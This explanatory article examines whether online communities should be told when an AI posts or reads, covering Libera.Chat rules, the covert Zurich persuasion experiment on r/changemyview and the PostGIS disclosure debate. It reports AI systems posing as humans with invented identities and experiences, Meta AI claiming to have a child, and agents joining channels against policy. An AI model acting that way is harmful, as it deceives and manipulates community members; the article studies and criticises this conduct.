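# Telling people in online communities when an AI is posting or reading

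## What it means for a language model to post or read in a channel

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive. Some now post messages in online chat channels and forums alongside people. Others only read what people write there, to summarise, translate or store it. Communities disagree about whether they owe their members a warning in either case, who should give it, and in what form.

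In their November 2024 guidelines, *Establishing an etiquette for LLM use on Libera.Chat*, the staff of the chat network Libera Chat asked that people learn "as soon as possible" when they are interacting with a language model or when one is seeing their activity. The staff suggested a prefix on each line a model writes, a notice in the channel's topic, or a message greeting each person who enters. The prefix can be as short as [LLM], which staff used in *Addressing Burnout*, Libera Chat's 2025 April Fools post about handing their support work to scripts.

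Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is a group text chat system that Jarkko Oikarinen of the University of Oulu in Finland invented in 1988. Many independent networks of servers still run it. One of them, Libera.Chat, serves free and open-source software projects and similar communities. Libera Chat, a Swedish nonprofit with an all-volunteer staff, runs the network.

The staff explained that some people dislike language models on privacy or ethical grounds, some feel uneasy about talking to one without knowing it, and others are delighted with them. The staff wanted everyone to feel welcome on the same network, and thought the best way to achieve this was to avoid surprising anyone with a model's presence.

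These reasons do not all support the same remedy. A label fully satisfies people who object only to not knowing. It does less for people worried about privacy, who can then stay quiet or leave, but whose words still reach the model if they keep talking. People who object to language models on ethical grounds (the staff did not specify which grounds) would presumably object to a clearly labelled model too.

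The guidelines were requests that staff described as not final, except for one rule that had the force of network policy, which was that anyone who wants to train a model on a channel's messages needs permission first. In May 2026 Libera Chat's members voted unanimously for a binding and much stricter policy, which superseded the guidelines. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) gives its full text. The older guidelines are still a good place to begin, because they are short and depend little on how one network works.

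### Channels, operators, topics and bridges

Libera Chat's *Basics of IRC*, a guide for newcomers, compares a channel to a group chat. But in a phone group, somebody usually added the members from a contact list, and most of them know one another. Anyone can enter a typical public channel by typing /join and its name, which starts with a # sign, and can use any nickname that isn't taken. People often stay connected for days without writing anything. A list at the side of the window shows the nicknames present, and most members know nothing else about who is reading.

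IRC servers have traditionally kept no message history for people who arrive later, so a lasting record of a channel exists only if somebody connected to it makes one. Some projects do this deliberately and publish the result, which IRC users call public logging. Under Libera Chat's *Network policies*, the channel's owners should authorise the logging and users should get notice of it, for example through the topic or an entry message. Operators should also consider how people might comment off the record and ask for certain logs to be removed. The 2024 guidelines covered reading as well as posting because they built on this older rule for software that records everything in a channel.

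A channel operator is roughly like the admin of a phone group or the moderator of a forum. According to Libera Chat's *Creating Channels*, the first person to enter an empty, unregistered channel gets temporary operator status, and gains ownership by registering the channel with ChanServ, an automated service run by the network. Operators can silence people, appoint other operators, and give someone "voice", a status that appears as a symbol beside the nickname and lets that person keep speaking when the operators have restricted the channel. Channels often give voice to their helper bots, so the symbol can be a clue that a nickname belongs to a bot. Operators also write the channel's rules, which the network respects as long as they fit network policy, according to Libera Chat's *Using Channels*, so the decision to allow a bot starts with the channel's operators.

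The topic is a line of text that most chat programs show at the top of the channel's window. On a new Libera.Chat channel, only operators can change it unless they loosen the setting. An entry message is a private notice sent automatically to each person who joins. GeekShed, another IRC network, gives an example from its own help channel, which includes a request for patience and a current wait of 2 to 15 minutes. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, says in its *TermsOfService* that people who use its IRC channels should check the topic and entry message when they join, since either may contain special rules or a warning about logging. Few phone groups have anything equivalent, and newcomers who don't know to check the topic and entry message can easily overlook them.

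A bridge is a program that copies messages between channels, often on different systems. According to Libera Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a bridge can connect IRC to Discord, Telegram, Matrix and other systems. It may give each remote participant a separate connection or represent all of them through one. A message in an IRC channel may come from somebody who has never used IRC, and a reply may reach people who aren't in the channel's list of nicknames. A notice in the channel topic on one side may not be visible on the other.

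### Four ways a model can be present

A bot is an account or connection that software runs, and it may have no language model in it. In an agent, a language model selects the bot's actions as it goes along, such as which channel to join and when to start a conversation. In August 2026, something of this kind visited the IndieWeb community, whose members build and run their own websites. Tantek (2026), a participant, described the visits as they happened. On 18 August a newcomer entered the community's chat and introduced itself much as a person would, but it answered none of the questions people asked it. The footer of the website it mentioned read "an AI learning to live". Early the next day, it and another such visitor apparently added themselves to the shared notes for an online meetup. One of the two entered the waiting room of the video call, where the organisers left it.

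On 20 August the same visitor joined the community's Slack workspace, which a bridge connects to its IRC channel. This time it admitted to being an AI and held a polite conversation, mostly in lower case, with relevant replies. Tantek found the timing of the replies stranger than their text. The community's older bots, such as Loqi, answer almost at once, but the visitor took between 6 and, apparently, 33 minutes. Tantek could not tell whether the delay was processing time, an imitation of human pace, or a person approving each reply. The visitor left without prompting, and the community banned its Slack account.

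According to Libera Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept deploying OpenClaw and Hermes agents on its chat network, although network policy forbade them. Several of the agents' administrators had emailed staff, apparently believing that the rules did not apply to their software.

An answering bot writes when somebody addresses it. Such bots existed long before language models, which have made their answers more convincing. Jorijn Schrijvershof runs one named Loki the Cat on the Fediverse, a collection of linked social networks on independent servers. The account posts stories from the technology news site Slashdot with cheeky comments. When someone replies, the software sends the article and the earlier conversation to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and posts the response. The interviewer in hou2600's *Jorijn Schrijvershof* thought the account was a friendly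 human for a couple of days. People can therefore start an exchange with a bot without knowing that it is one.

Some bots fall between the agent and the answering bot because they follow a fixed rule but nobody calls them. In 2024 Facebook tested an assistant that replied in a group when a question had gone unanswered for an hour. In an education forum, it replied that it had a child in a New York City programme for gifted pupils. The programmer Simon Willison called that reply "inexcusable" in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*.

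People also use models to help write messages that they post themselves. Suppose a newcomer to a support channel asks why a program will not start, and a regular asks a chatbot and pastes its answer under their own nickname. Another member, who is writing in a second language, asks a model to correct the grammar of a message they wrote. Labeling either account as a bot would be wrong, because both belong to humans. The model supplied the content of the first message but only corrected the grammar of the second, and any rule about "AI messages" has to draw a line somewhere between the two.

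It is also harder to say whether a person or a model is posting when the model writes to others on the person's behalf. Many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to Slack. Willison (2026) quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that staff really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, even one they would happily do if the coworker asked. Presumably they knew that a model was writing, and for whom. This is an anecdote from one workplace, but it suggests that some discomfort remains even when people know these things.

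A model that only reads leaves the fewest traces. If a member who follows a channel in a foreign language turns on a translation feature in their chat program, every message anyone writes there passes through a language model, quite possibly on some company's computers. Nobody else can see this, since no new nickname appears in the list and no message appears in the channel. Tools that summarise a day's discussion for people who missed it, or store it for later training, can also go unnoticed. Because these models post no lines that could carry a prefix, their presence has to be disclosed in the topic, the entry message or an announcement.

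People in a channel can't easily check where their text goes after a language model reads it. Libera Chat staff now assume that every LLM function sends everything it observes to an outside service, which might store it and pass it on, because they see no reasonable way to prove otherwise. Bots that post also read. An answering bot may process only the lines addressed to it or everything in the channel, and its replies look the same either way.

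### Permission, disclosure and responsibility

Arguments about whether a community "allows AI" tend to combine three separate questions: whether the model may be in the channel, whether the people there know about it, and who is responsible for what it does. The 2024 guidelines had a rule on each, because a model can, for example, be allowed in a channel whose members don't know about it.

On permission, the staff's starting point was that language models were welcome on the network, both to take in text and to post it. Anyone who wanted to run an interactive script or bot in somebody else's channel, however, had to get the agreement of its founders and operators. The word "interactive" left a gap. A member whose software silently summarised the channel was supposed to tell people, but needed permission only to train a model on the text. (The 2026 policy closed the gap by requiring permission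 for any processing of a channel's content by a language model.)

The "as soon as possible" rule required disclosure but did not specify who had to make it. For an answering bot, the obvious candidate is its administrator, the person who runs it. For a translation feature, it can only be the member who switched it on, because no one else, including the operators, can see it. By default, only operators can write the topic, so that member has to either ask them to add a notice there or post one in the channel, where it scrolls away.

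Telling people that an AI is present does not mean they agree to it. The IndieWeb visitor had admitted on Slack to being an AI, and the community banned its account anyway. Tantek had already concluded from the earlier visits that the community would have to state more clearly that its chat and meetups were for humans only. An AI can also be approved without being disclosed to everyone, as when a channel's operators approve a summarising bot, nobody mentions it in the topic, and people who join a month later don't know it is there.

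The staff held the people who run LLM scripts and bots responsible for the output, and added that others may share the blame because of their prompts. A member who coaxes a bot into posting abuse could therefore answer for it along with the administrator. Late in 2026 Libera.Chat introduced bot mode, a setting that lets a connection declare itself a bot, but the staff member She pointed out in *New And Upcoming Features* that it does not indicate who is responsible for the bot. The Facebook assistant had an obvious owner, the company that ran the site. In the IndieWeb case, Tantek named no person behind the visitor and could not establish whether a person was controlling it. The community could act only against an account, and Tantek warned that the same thing could happen again with another bot.

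## The case for always telling people

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit. Unlike the IndieWeb community, the forum's members didn't know an AI was present, and the researchers didn't tell the moderators either. The experiment is relevant to nearly every reason people give for always disclosing a model's presence. But those reasons are separate, and one that justifies labeling an agent may not justify announcing a translation feature.

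### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a person posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster gives its author a "delta" (∆). The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that the forum has almost four million users.

Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the "community aligned" treatment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. In the personalised treatment, a separate model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments,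 and the models writing the reply received those guesses.

For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies. Another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for the profiling model, which said that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though they had done neither.

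In many comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. The forum's moderators reported in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* mentions one that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against banning paid surrogacy. The public archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026) ran them through a language model, which classified 42.9% as claiming some identity in the first person. They checked a sample of the classifications by hand and found no systematic errors.

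The draft gives these rates of success:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on past winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers also compared these rates with those of individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the year before. Personalised comments had a higher rate than about 99% of these members.

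The rates come from only 478 observations. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts, but left out the more than half that users later deleted. The Decoder gives larger totals for the whole experiment, 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a rate of just under 8%, still nearly three times the human rate but well below the draft's best figures. The personal profile seems to have added very little, since the models that saw only the post did almost as well. The advantage may have come from the models' writing, from choosing the best of 16 drafts, or from the invented biographies, and the experiment wasn't designed in a way that could separate these.

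None of the comments carried an AI label. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The experiment is evidence that undisclosed models can persuade people in a real community, but it had no labelled comments for comparison. If the same text had begun with [LLM], posters might have skipped it, or they might have argued with it and awarded just as many deltas.

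The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment and listed the 13 accounts that Reddit had not already removed. By then the university's ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it also said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

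Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but that such advice isn't binding.

The researchers defended the study by saying that people ask for counterarguments on this forum, that a human had reviewed every comment, and that the subject mattered enough to justify breaking the rules. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that they also argued that only people who didn't know an AI was posting could show how the public would respond to an unidentified bad actor. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same question on a downloaded copy of the forum,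 without experimenting on anyone without their consent. A copy can't show how a live community reacts, which was the researchers' point. The researchers at first refused to withhold the work, but within days of the public announcement they decided not to publish it. According to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), they have since apologised.

### Hidden models make manipulation cheap

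The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an alarming version of this worry in a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. Dennett called software that passes for a person online a "counterfeit person" and wanted the law to ban making or distributing it. Even if people learn to expose the fakes, Dennett wrote, they will enormously damage trust between humans. Dennett also argued that democracy needs informed consent, which counterfeit people can undermine by playing on citizens' fears and anxieties to talk them into views that make them easier to manipulate next time, or by distracting them until they stop paying attention. As a remedy, Dennett suggested a watermark like the hidden pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes. Phones and computers could detect it in AI output and warn the user, and the law could set severe penalties for removing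 it.

In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) called the essay alarmist. Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett had undercut his own argument, because his theory of mind treats a system as having beliefs whenever that is a useful way to predict it, and a convincing chatbot might qualify. Another reader replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, and a rule against passing for human can be justified whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

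The Zurich experiment supports the claim about cost. A small team ran more than 30 accounts for four months, and the main human work on each comment was apparently checking it. Models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that matched participants with either a model or a human persuader. As in the Zurich experiment, the participants did not learn which they had.

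A hidden persuader's effect depends on whether it gets the chance to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point when answers are reduced to support or no support. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The quiet version seldom had a chance to raise the subject. Even after the team added features that nudged people towards economic topics, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

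Most chat channels offer a persuader few openings too. A support channel for mail software rarely turns to politics, and a bot that kept raising the subject would stand out. On r/changemyview, every post is an invitation to persuade. Dennett's argument is therefore much stronger for a debate forum than for the typical IRC channel. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues also knew that they were using a chatbot, and one conversation moved them a long way. A bare AI label may thus do little to protect people from good arguments in a bad cause. (According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), it is disclosure of the intent to persuade that reduces persuasion.)

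The argument from manipulation applies to agents and answering bots that could pass for people. It applies less clearly to members who use a model to write under their own names, and the Zurich accounts complicate that distinction. A person approved every comment, so under a rule that exempted all assisted writing, the researchers could have avoided disclosure by describing themselves as people posting with AI help. Labels on posts also would not have revealed the profiling, in which a model read what people had written across Reddit. Reading alone manipulates nobody, but a model that writes posts can use the resulting profile to manipulate people.

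### Who is speaking affects what a claim is worth

Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, argues that people ask a group instead of a search engine because they want to hear from somebody who has lived through the same thing, or want the sympathy and outrage that a human reader may feel, or both. Fiesler has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask what to do. Members reply from experience, usually with some kindness ("We've all been there"). Fiesler writes that it would be "borderline cruel" for a chatbot to claim it had cared for a diabetic child. Yet a model trained on millions of such posts will tend to make that claim, because similar replies usually follow the question.

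Jaidka and Ahmed found claims of first-hand experience in 64.7% of the Zurich comments. They compared this with earlier studies of the same forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority of any kind, but they did not compare humans and models within the same threads. A claim of first-hand experience gives readers a reason to believe something they can't check. When a shelter worker says a policy hurts victims, people give the statement weight because the speaker was there. If a model wrote it, nobody was there, and the statement has no more value than the model's other guesses.

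The harm also reaches members who never spoke to a bot. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people on r/changemyview would now trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A real survivor who tells their story there now faces readers who suspect it is made up. A statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also said the researchers had wronged the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated.

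A label would have removed these grounds for belief on r/changemyview. In the Facebook case, a false claim appeared despite a label. In April 2024, a parent in a private New York group of tens of thousands asked about experiences with a child who was both gifted and disabled, especially in two of the city's programmes. The top-ranked comment said "I have a child who is also 2e" (twice exceptional, meaning gifted and disabled) and praised a named school. According to 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (2024), the comment appeared under the name "Meta AI", and the group showed a tag reading "Meta AI enabled".

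The parent noticed at once and replied "What in the Black Mirror is this?!", a reference to a television series about sinister technology. The assistant eventually conceded that it was a language model without experiences or children. The label probably let readers discount the claim, but it didn't stop the software from making it, or from placing an invented recommendation of a school at the top of the replies. The same week, in a forum near Boston for giving away unwanted goods, the assistant offered a camera and an air conditioner that did not exist. This caused confusion, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Labelled bots therefore also need a rule against claiming a human life. Meta said that new technology may not always return the response the company intends.

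On this argument, agents and answering bots need a label, and so does a pasted AI reply that includes somebody's supposed experience. A label isn't needed when a member asks a model to correct the grammar of a true story, because the story is still true, or when a model only reads, because no claims are posted.

### People choose whom to talk to

People who would not knowingly talk to a bot lose that choice when nobody tells them, even if the bot is honest, harmless and accurate. The moderators of r/changemyview based much of their case on this. They called the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value" and wrote that people do not come there to discuss their views with AI. For the same reason, they left the comments up for a while after exposing the accounts so that members could see whom they had been arguing with, though by then it was too late for members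 to choose.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a weaker duty: a model may play a role, such as a customer support agent, but must say that it is an AI when asked directly. That would help people who are already suspicious. On r/changemyview, according to the Zurich draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the accounts' comments, so hardly anyone would have thought to ask. In the Facebook group, the assistant admitted it was an AI when questioned, but only after it had given its false answer. Supporters of this argument want the notice to come first because people can only choose who they talk to if they know before they start.

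The argument from choice clearly applies to a model that only reads, unlike the arguments from manipulation and from lived experience. A person who describes an illness in a small channel has some idea of who is listening, and a summarising tool adds a listener they did not choose. That idea was always rough, since anyone could sit silently in most public channels and some projects publish their logs. But a reading model makes it likely that a company receives every line, and people may care about that more than about one more stranger. The argument is weaker when someone uses AI to help write their posts, because the person others chose to talk to is still there.

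The argument that people should have a choice also supports more than disclosure. Willison complained that the Zurich comments were both "unrequested and undisclosed", and a label would have fixed only the second problem. Members of the parents' group objected to an automated answer in a community of humans even though they could see that it came from an AI.

The moderators' post on Reddit drew some 1,500 comments in the first days, many of them angry. The reaction shows that some people care a great deal about being told, but not how common such objections are, because people who comment on an announcement like that are hardly a random sample of a forum with millions of users.

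### Effort meant for a person

Someone might spend half an hour writing to a stranger who says they have just lost a job, because they think the message will help a person a little. If an AI agent made up the story, that half hour is wasted, and a model can produce such stories all day.

Participants in the Facebook thread noticed this imbalance. Some remarked that the exchange could go on forever because the bot would never stop responding. Another member wrote that an automated answer ignored why the parent had asked a community group. The complaint is about care that the parent did not receive, and in a good discussion both sides make an effort.

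The argument applies most strongly to agents that start conversations and post requests for help. It is weaker where the reply has other readers. In a public support channel, a careful answer to a bot's question may still help the next person who searches the logs, and the helper may not mind much who asked. Pasted text falls in between, because a regular may take ten seconds to paste a chatbot's answer that a newcomer then puzzles over for an hour, believing a knowledgeable person had thought about their problem. The argument doesn't apply to a model that only reads, since it requests nothing from anyone, or to the grammar correction.

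A label also lets people put in little or no effort without feeling rude. The OpenAI staff who disliked requests from a coworker's ChatGPT presumably knew the requests came from an AI, and could at least decide how much time to spend on them.

### Someone to answer for it

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale offers a reason based on accountability. In Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), Pasquale lists four "new laws of robotics". One is that AI should not counterfeit humanity, a position close to Dennett's. Another is that AI systems must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. Brooklyn Law Notes' *The New Laws* explains that although accidents in which a system escapes its maker's control may be unavoidable, some person or entity should still be responsible for them.

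After the Zurich researchers came forward, the moderators could cite an approval number and complain to a university and its ethics commission, which led to a formal warning and a promise of stricter review. The IndieWeb community could only ban an account. The moderators got this response even though they and the university withheld the researchers' names. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and naming a volunteer who runs a bot in a hobby channel could expose them to similar abuse. Giving the channel's operators a contact address may be better than publishing a name.

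A bare [LLM] prefix or bot flag doesn't identify anyone, so this argument calls for a notice that also includes a contact. Agents, answering bots and models that only read need such a notice most. When a model only reads, members need someone they can ask where the text goes or ask to stop the reading. People who post text that a model wrote or polished are already as accountable for it, under their own nicknames, as anyone else in the channel is for their posts.

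Knowing who owns an AI doesn't guarantee that the owner will find and remove its bad answers. Facebook users could tell that Meta ran Meta AI, but Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton who publicised the parents' group exchange, told 404 Media that Facebook was leaving that work to the group's moderators and members.

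## The case against a general duty to tell

Labelling a true story because a model corrected its grammar makes little sense. Opponents of a general duty to disclose think there are enough exceptions like this to justify rejecting the rule, or that the rule targets the wrong thing. In June 2026 the developers of PostGIS, free software for storing and searching map data in a database, debated many of the opponents' reasons on a public mailing list (PostGIS, 2026). They discussed code as well as conversation, but their disagreements were much like those people in a chat channel would have.

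### The PostGIS debate

Greg Troxel, who maintained the PostGIS package for the pkgsrc software collection, started the thread on 9 June. Two related mapping projects, QGIS and GDAL, had recently adopted rules on AI. GDAL at first accepted AI-written changes if submitters understood them, then banned nearly all such changes after a short trial. In *LLM policy*, Troxel (2026) preferred GDAL's approach. But whatever PostGIS chose, Troxel wanted contributors to disclose any use of a model up front, unless they had used it only to understand something.

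Darafei Praliaskouski, who sits on the project's steering committee, replied that the code of conduct already covered AIs. The code welcomes participation by "everyone", no matter "how you identify yourself or how others perceive you". He wrote that anyone who doubted this could think of a model as a human's brain prosthesis, since there was still a person behind it. He saw no need for a deeper policy. Sandro Santilli, another developer, agreed that the project shouldn't have a policy on which tools people use.

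Troxel called this reading of the code "completely unreasonable", arguing that such statements protect individual humans, that nobody had discussed extending them, and that the claim more or less assumed that programs have the same rights as people. Regina Obe, a core developer, said she had always thought "everyone" extended beyond humans, and that an AI that was helpful and played well in a community deserved the same consideration as others. Troxel answered "I feel unwelcome in this community!" and explained that the exchange felt like being accused of violating the community's standards by refusing to grant computers human rights. Obe apologised for the discomfort and called the dispute a difference of opinion. GDAL developer Even Rouault was "very shocked" that anyone could count a language model as "someone".

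A community can welcome an AI and still want to know that it is one, so whether "everyone" includes AIs does not settle whether people should disclose them. Obe herself wrote the next day that contributors should credit a model that helped write their code, as they would any other author.

The developers' online meeting on 16 June was mostly about packaging, but the minutes included a line about how to explain "why we don't need an LLM Policy". Troxel asked whether the meeting had rejected a policy or had agreed that existing rules settled the question of disclosure. Obe replied that the line referred to broader guidance for contributors, which was still in progress, and offered to delete the line. On 18 June Santilli wrote that contributors should clearly identify code written by a model, and that the thread had convinced him the project did need a policy.

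Troxel gave up the package and left the list on 19 June. Later that day Obe reported decisions that the human is responsible for what a model does and that any contribution largely written by a model should have an "Assisted By" line naming the model. Nobody had called a vote on the list about either decision. Obe also thought a written policy was worthwhile and was reading other projects' versions.

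Two days later, Rouault counted 177 proposed changes that one account had opened in four days, and suspected it was an agent with no human control. The account belonged to Praliaskouski, who was using AI to work through the project's backlog of about 331 tickets and had produced patches for around 200 of them. He had merged 43 of the smaller ones, and said he had reviewed them and took full responsibility. Rouault, who had earlier fixed some of the bugs involved, resented having "served as a guinea pig" and objected that the wider community had received no warning. His complaint was about the volume of changes and the lack of consultation, so a line naming the model would not have answered it.

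The Open Source Geospatial Foundation, the umbrella body for PostGIS and GDAL, also responded. In *Concerning LLM slope happening on PostGIS*, Ticheler (2026) wrote for its board that each project could decide whether to ban AI contributions, but that agentic AI should not be considered subject to any project's code of conduct. That contradicts Praliaskouski's reading. On 2 July, Santilli was still discussing copyright in the thread, and nobody had announced a finished policy there.

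### One message with five amounts of help

Obe had trouble saying where the duty to credit a model should stop. She was unsure whether one difficult line of code needs an "Assisted By" if a search engine's AI mode helped with it. She would never credit an ordinary search engine that led her to somebody's recipe. Opponents of a general duty argue that there is no clear boundary between correcting, translating, rewording and drafting, so any line drawn between them is arbitrary.

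Suppose Ana belongs to a support channel for mail software, and a newcomer writes that their spam filter stopped working after an update. Ana once had the same problem.

1. **Spelling.** Ana writes "I had this too. I deleted the cache folder and it was fine again, not sure why", and a model corrects two typing errors.
2. **Translation.** Ana writes the same thing in Portuguese, and a model turns it into English.
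3. **Rewording.** Ana asks a model to make the message clearer, and posts the result: "This is a known problem. Delete the cache folder and the filter will work again."
4. **Drafting from notes.** Ana types "cache folder, delete it", and a model writes three paragraphs, including an explanation of how the update changed the format of the cache. Ana reads them, finds them plausible and posts them.
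5. **Full drafting.** Ana pastes the newcomer's question into a chatbot and posts the answer without reading it. It begins "I had the same issue last week" and recommends a setting Ana has never touched.

The corrected spelling misleads nobody. The translation might make the newcomer think Ana is fluent in English, but it contains nothing false about the filter. The rewording does mislead, even though Ana knows everything the message is about, because it turns one person's lucky fix into a known problem with a certain cure. The draft from notes makes Ana seem to understand cache formats, but she won't be able to answer a follow-up question. Nobody has checked any of the unread answer, which includes an invented experience.

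The number of words the model wrote is a poor guide to harm. It wrote every word of the translation, which was harmless, while the rewording did harm by dropping "not sure why". A label on the reworded message would not show the newcomer that a doubt had been removed, so Ana would help more by putting it back. If Ana had checked the drafted explanation against the software's release notes, it would be misleading only about her expertise. The newcomer needs Ana to be able to vouch for each claim in the message.

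People also use models in ways that hardly show in the text. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into chat groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, and each of the others had one of four tools. Among people who could consult a chat assistant, only 13–16% of comments shared text with what it had written. Another tool gave feedback on drafts, and in the discussion of cats and dogs, people posted their original comment unchanged in 41.7% of cases. A rule covering any use of AI would require a label on those unchanged comments, even though a human wrote every word.

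Møller and colleagues would label text copied directly from a model, but perhaps not a draft revised with its help. Software projects draw the line elsewhere. GDAL's *LLM tool policy* requires people to indicate any use of a model and to say who or what wrote each part. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, only encourages a note when a model was a "significant input" to a code change. It is stricter about discussions, where people must label any text from a model and set it apart from their own. The *AI Policy* of GCC, a widely used compiler, requires an "Assisted-by:" tag on anything that includes text or code a model generated.

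This variety shows that where to draw the line is partly a choice, but a line that is arbitrary for the middle cases can still separate the clear ones. The law treats people as adults from a particular birthday, though nobody matures overnight. A community could reasonably exempt spelling and translation, require a label on answers posted unread, and ask people in between to post only what they can vouch for. An agent that joins a channel by itself isn't on Ana's scale, because no person is writing with its help. The boundary problem is therefore a good objection to a duty that covers all AI help, but not to a duty to label agents and answering bots.

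### Who bears the burden

People who obey a disclosure rule have to do the labelling and accept whatever readers think of AI text, and in experiments readers often think less of it. People who ignore the rule face no consequences unless somebody catches them, so the rule burdens honest people most.

A general duty to tell can also expose private information. Suppose a dyslexic member of a channel writes rough notes and has a model turn them into sentences. If every message carries an [LLM] prefix, other members will eventually ask why, and an honest answer would reveal the dyslexia. Members who write in a second language face a milder version of the same problem.

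Praliaskouski wrote that in earlier communities his non-British English had put him in the "not human enough" category, so he opposed measuring how human each contributor was. Troxel was sorry about the mistreatment, but called it "an unsupportable leap" to conclude that communities must not mistreat non-humans. Troxel is right, but the experience still matters for people, because members who start looking for AI text may suspect anyone whose English reads strangely.

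Obe compared banning AI to telling someone that their guide dog is not welcome, which in effect keeps the person out too. Troxel answered that the law had more or less settled the question of assistance animals, and that people with allergies also have a claim. The comparison works better against banning AI than against labelling it, since everyone in the room can see a guide dog. But someone who relies on a writing aid may want the privacy that the dog's owner doesn't have.

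The drawbacks of a label also depend on how the community treats labelled work. On a mailing list for developers who use the programming language Haskell, Moritz (2026) asked a supporter of mandatory disclosure whether AI-assisted work was acceptable if its author met every requirement on disclosure, understanding, responsibility and quality. Moritz reasoned that if it wasn't, the label did more than record where the work came from, because it also marked work that the project did not fully accept.

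The best response is to explicitly exempt help with language, so that dyslexic members and people writing in a second language don't have to explain anything. If a label is still needed, it should describe what the model did, not why the person needed it. Some people will falsely describe a pasted answer as a translation, but operators can deal with bad answers however they were produced. A bot's administrator doesn't face this burden, because they don't have to reveal a disability and may need to write only one notice.

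### Judging a message by what it says

Obe's slogan was "Judge the acts, not the thing". Santilli similarly argued that maintainers should feel free to refuse any code that is too hard to review, and that humans also submit bloated or malicious work. GeoServer, another mapping project, has moved some way in this direction. In July, Andrea (2026) proposed an AI policy that targeted "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output, rather than explicitly banning AI from channels for human conversation.

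*Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) describes a community that pays little attention to whether AI was involved. House086 is China's largest online forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their carers. The paper analyses 337 cases since the arrival of ChatGPT in which a member brought up AI, for instance by asking about a chatbot's reading of their medical reports. When an AI's interpretation frightened one patient, members checked the reports themselves, reassured the patient and gave practical advice. Only one briefly suggested that the AI had misread the reports. Across the forum, replies often addressed the medical or emotional need without mentioning the AI.

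This gives some support to the view that members can look past the use of AI and help the person. But the members of House086 knew about the AI because the posters had told them. He found the cases by searching for words related to AI, so his search would miss people who used a chatbot without mentioning it. The study is better evidence that a community can respond calmly to disclosure than that it can do without disclosure.

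Judging a message on its merits also takes time. Troxel had helped to review an AI-written change to hamlib, a library for controlling radios. The code and its description were wordy, and several people struggled to work out whether the change was correct before deciding it was misguided. Troxel thought a trained engineer would have made a much smaller change and explained it more concisely. Reviewers who know that a model wrote something can check for plausible-looking mistakes from the start, or decline to review it.

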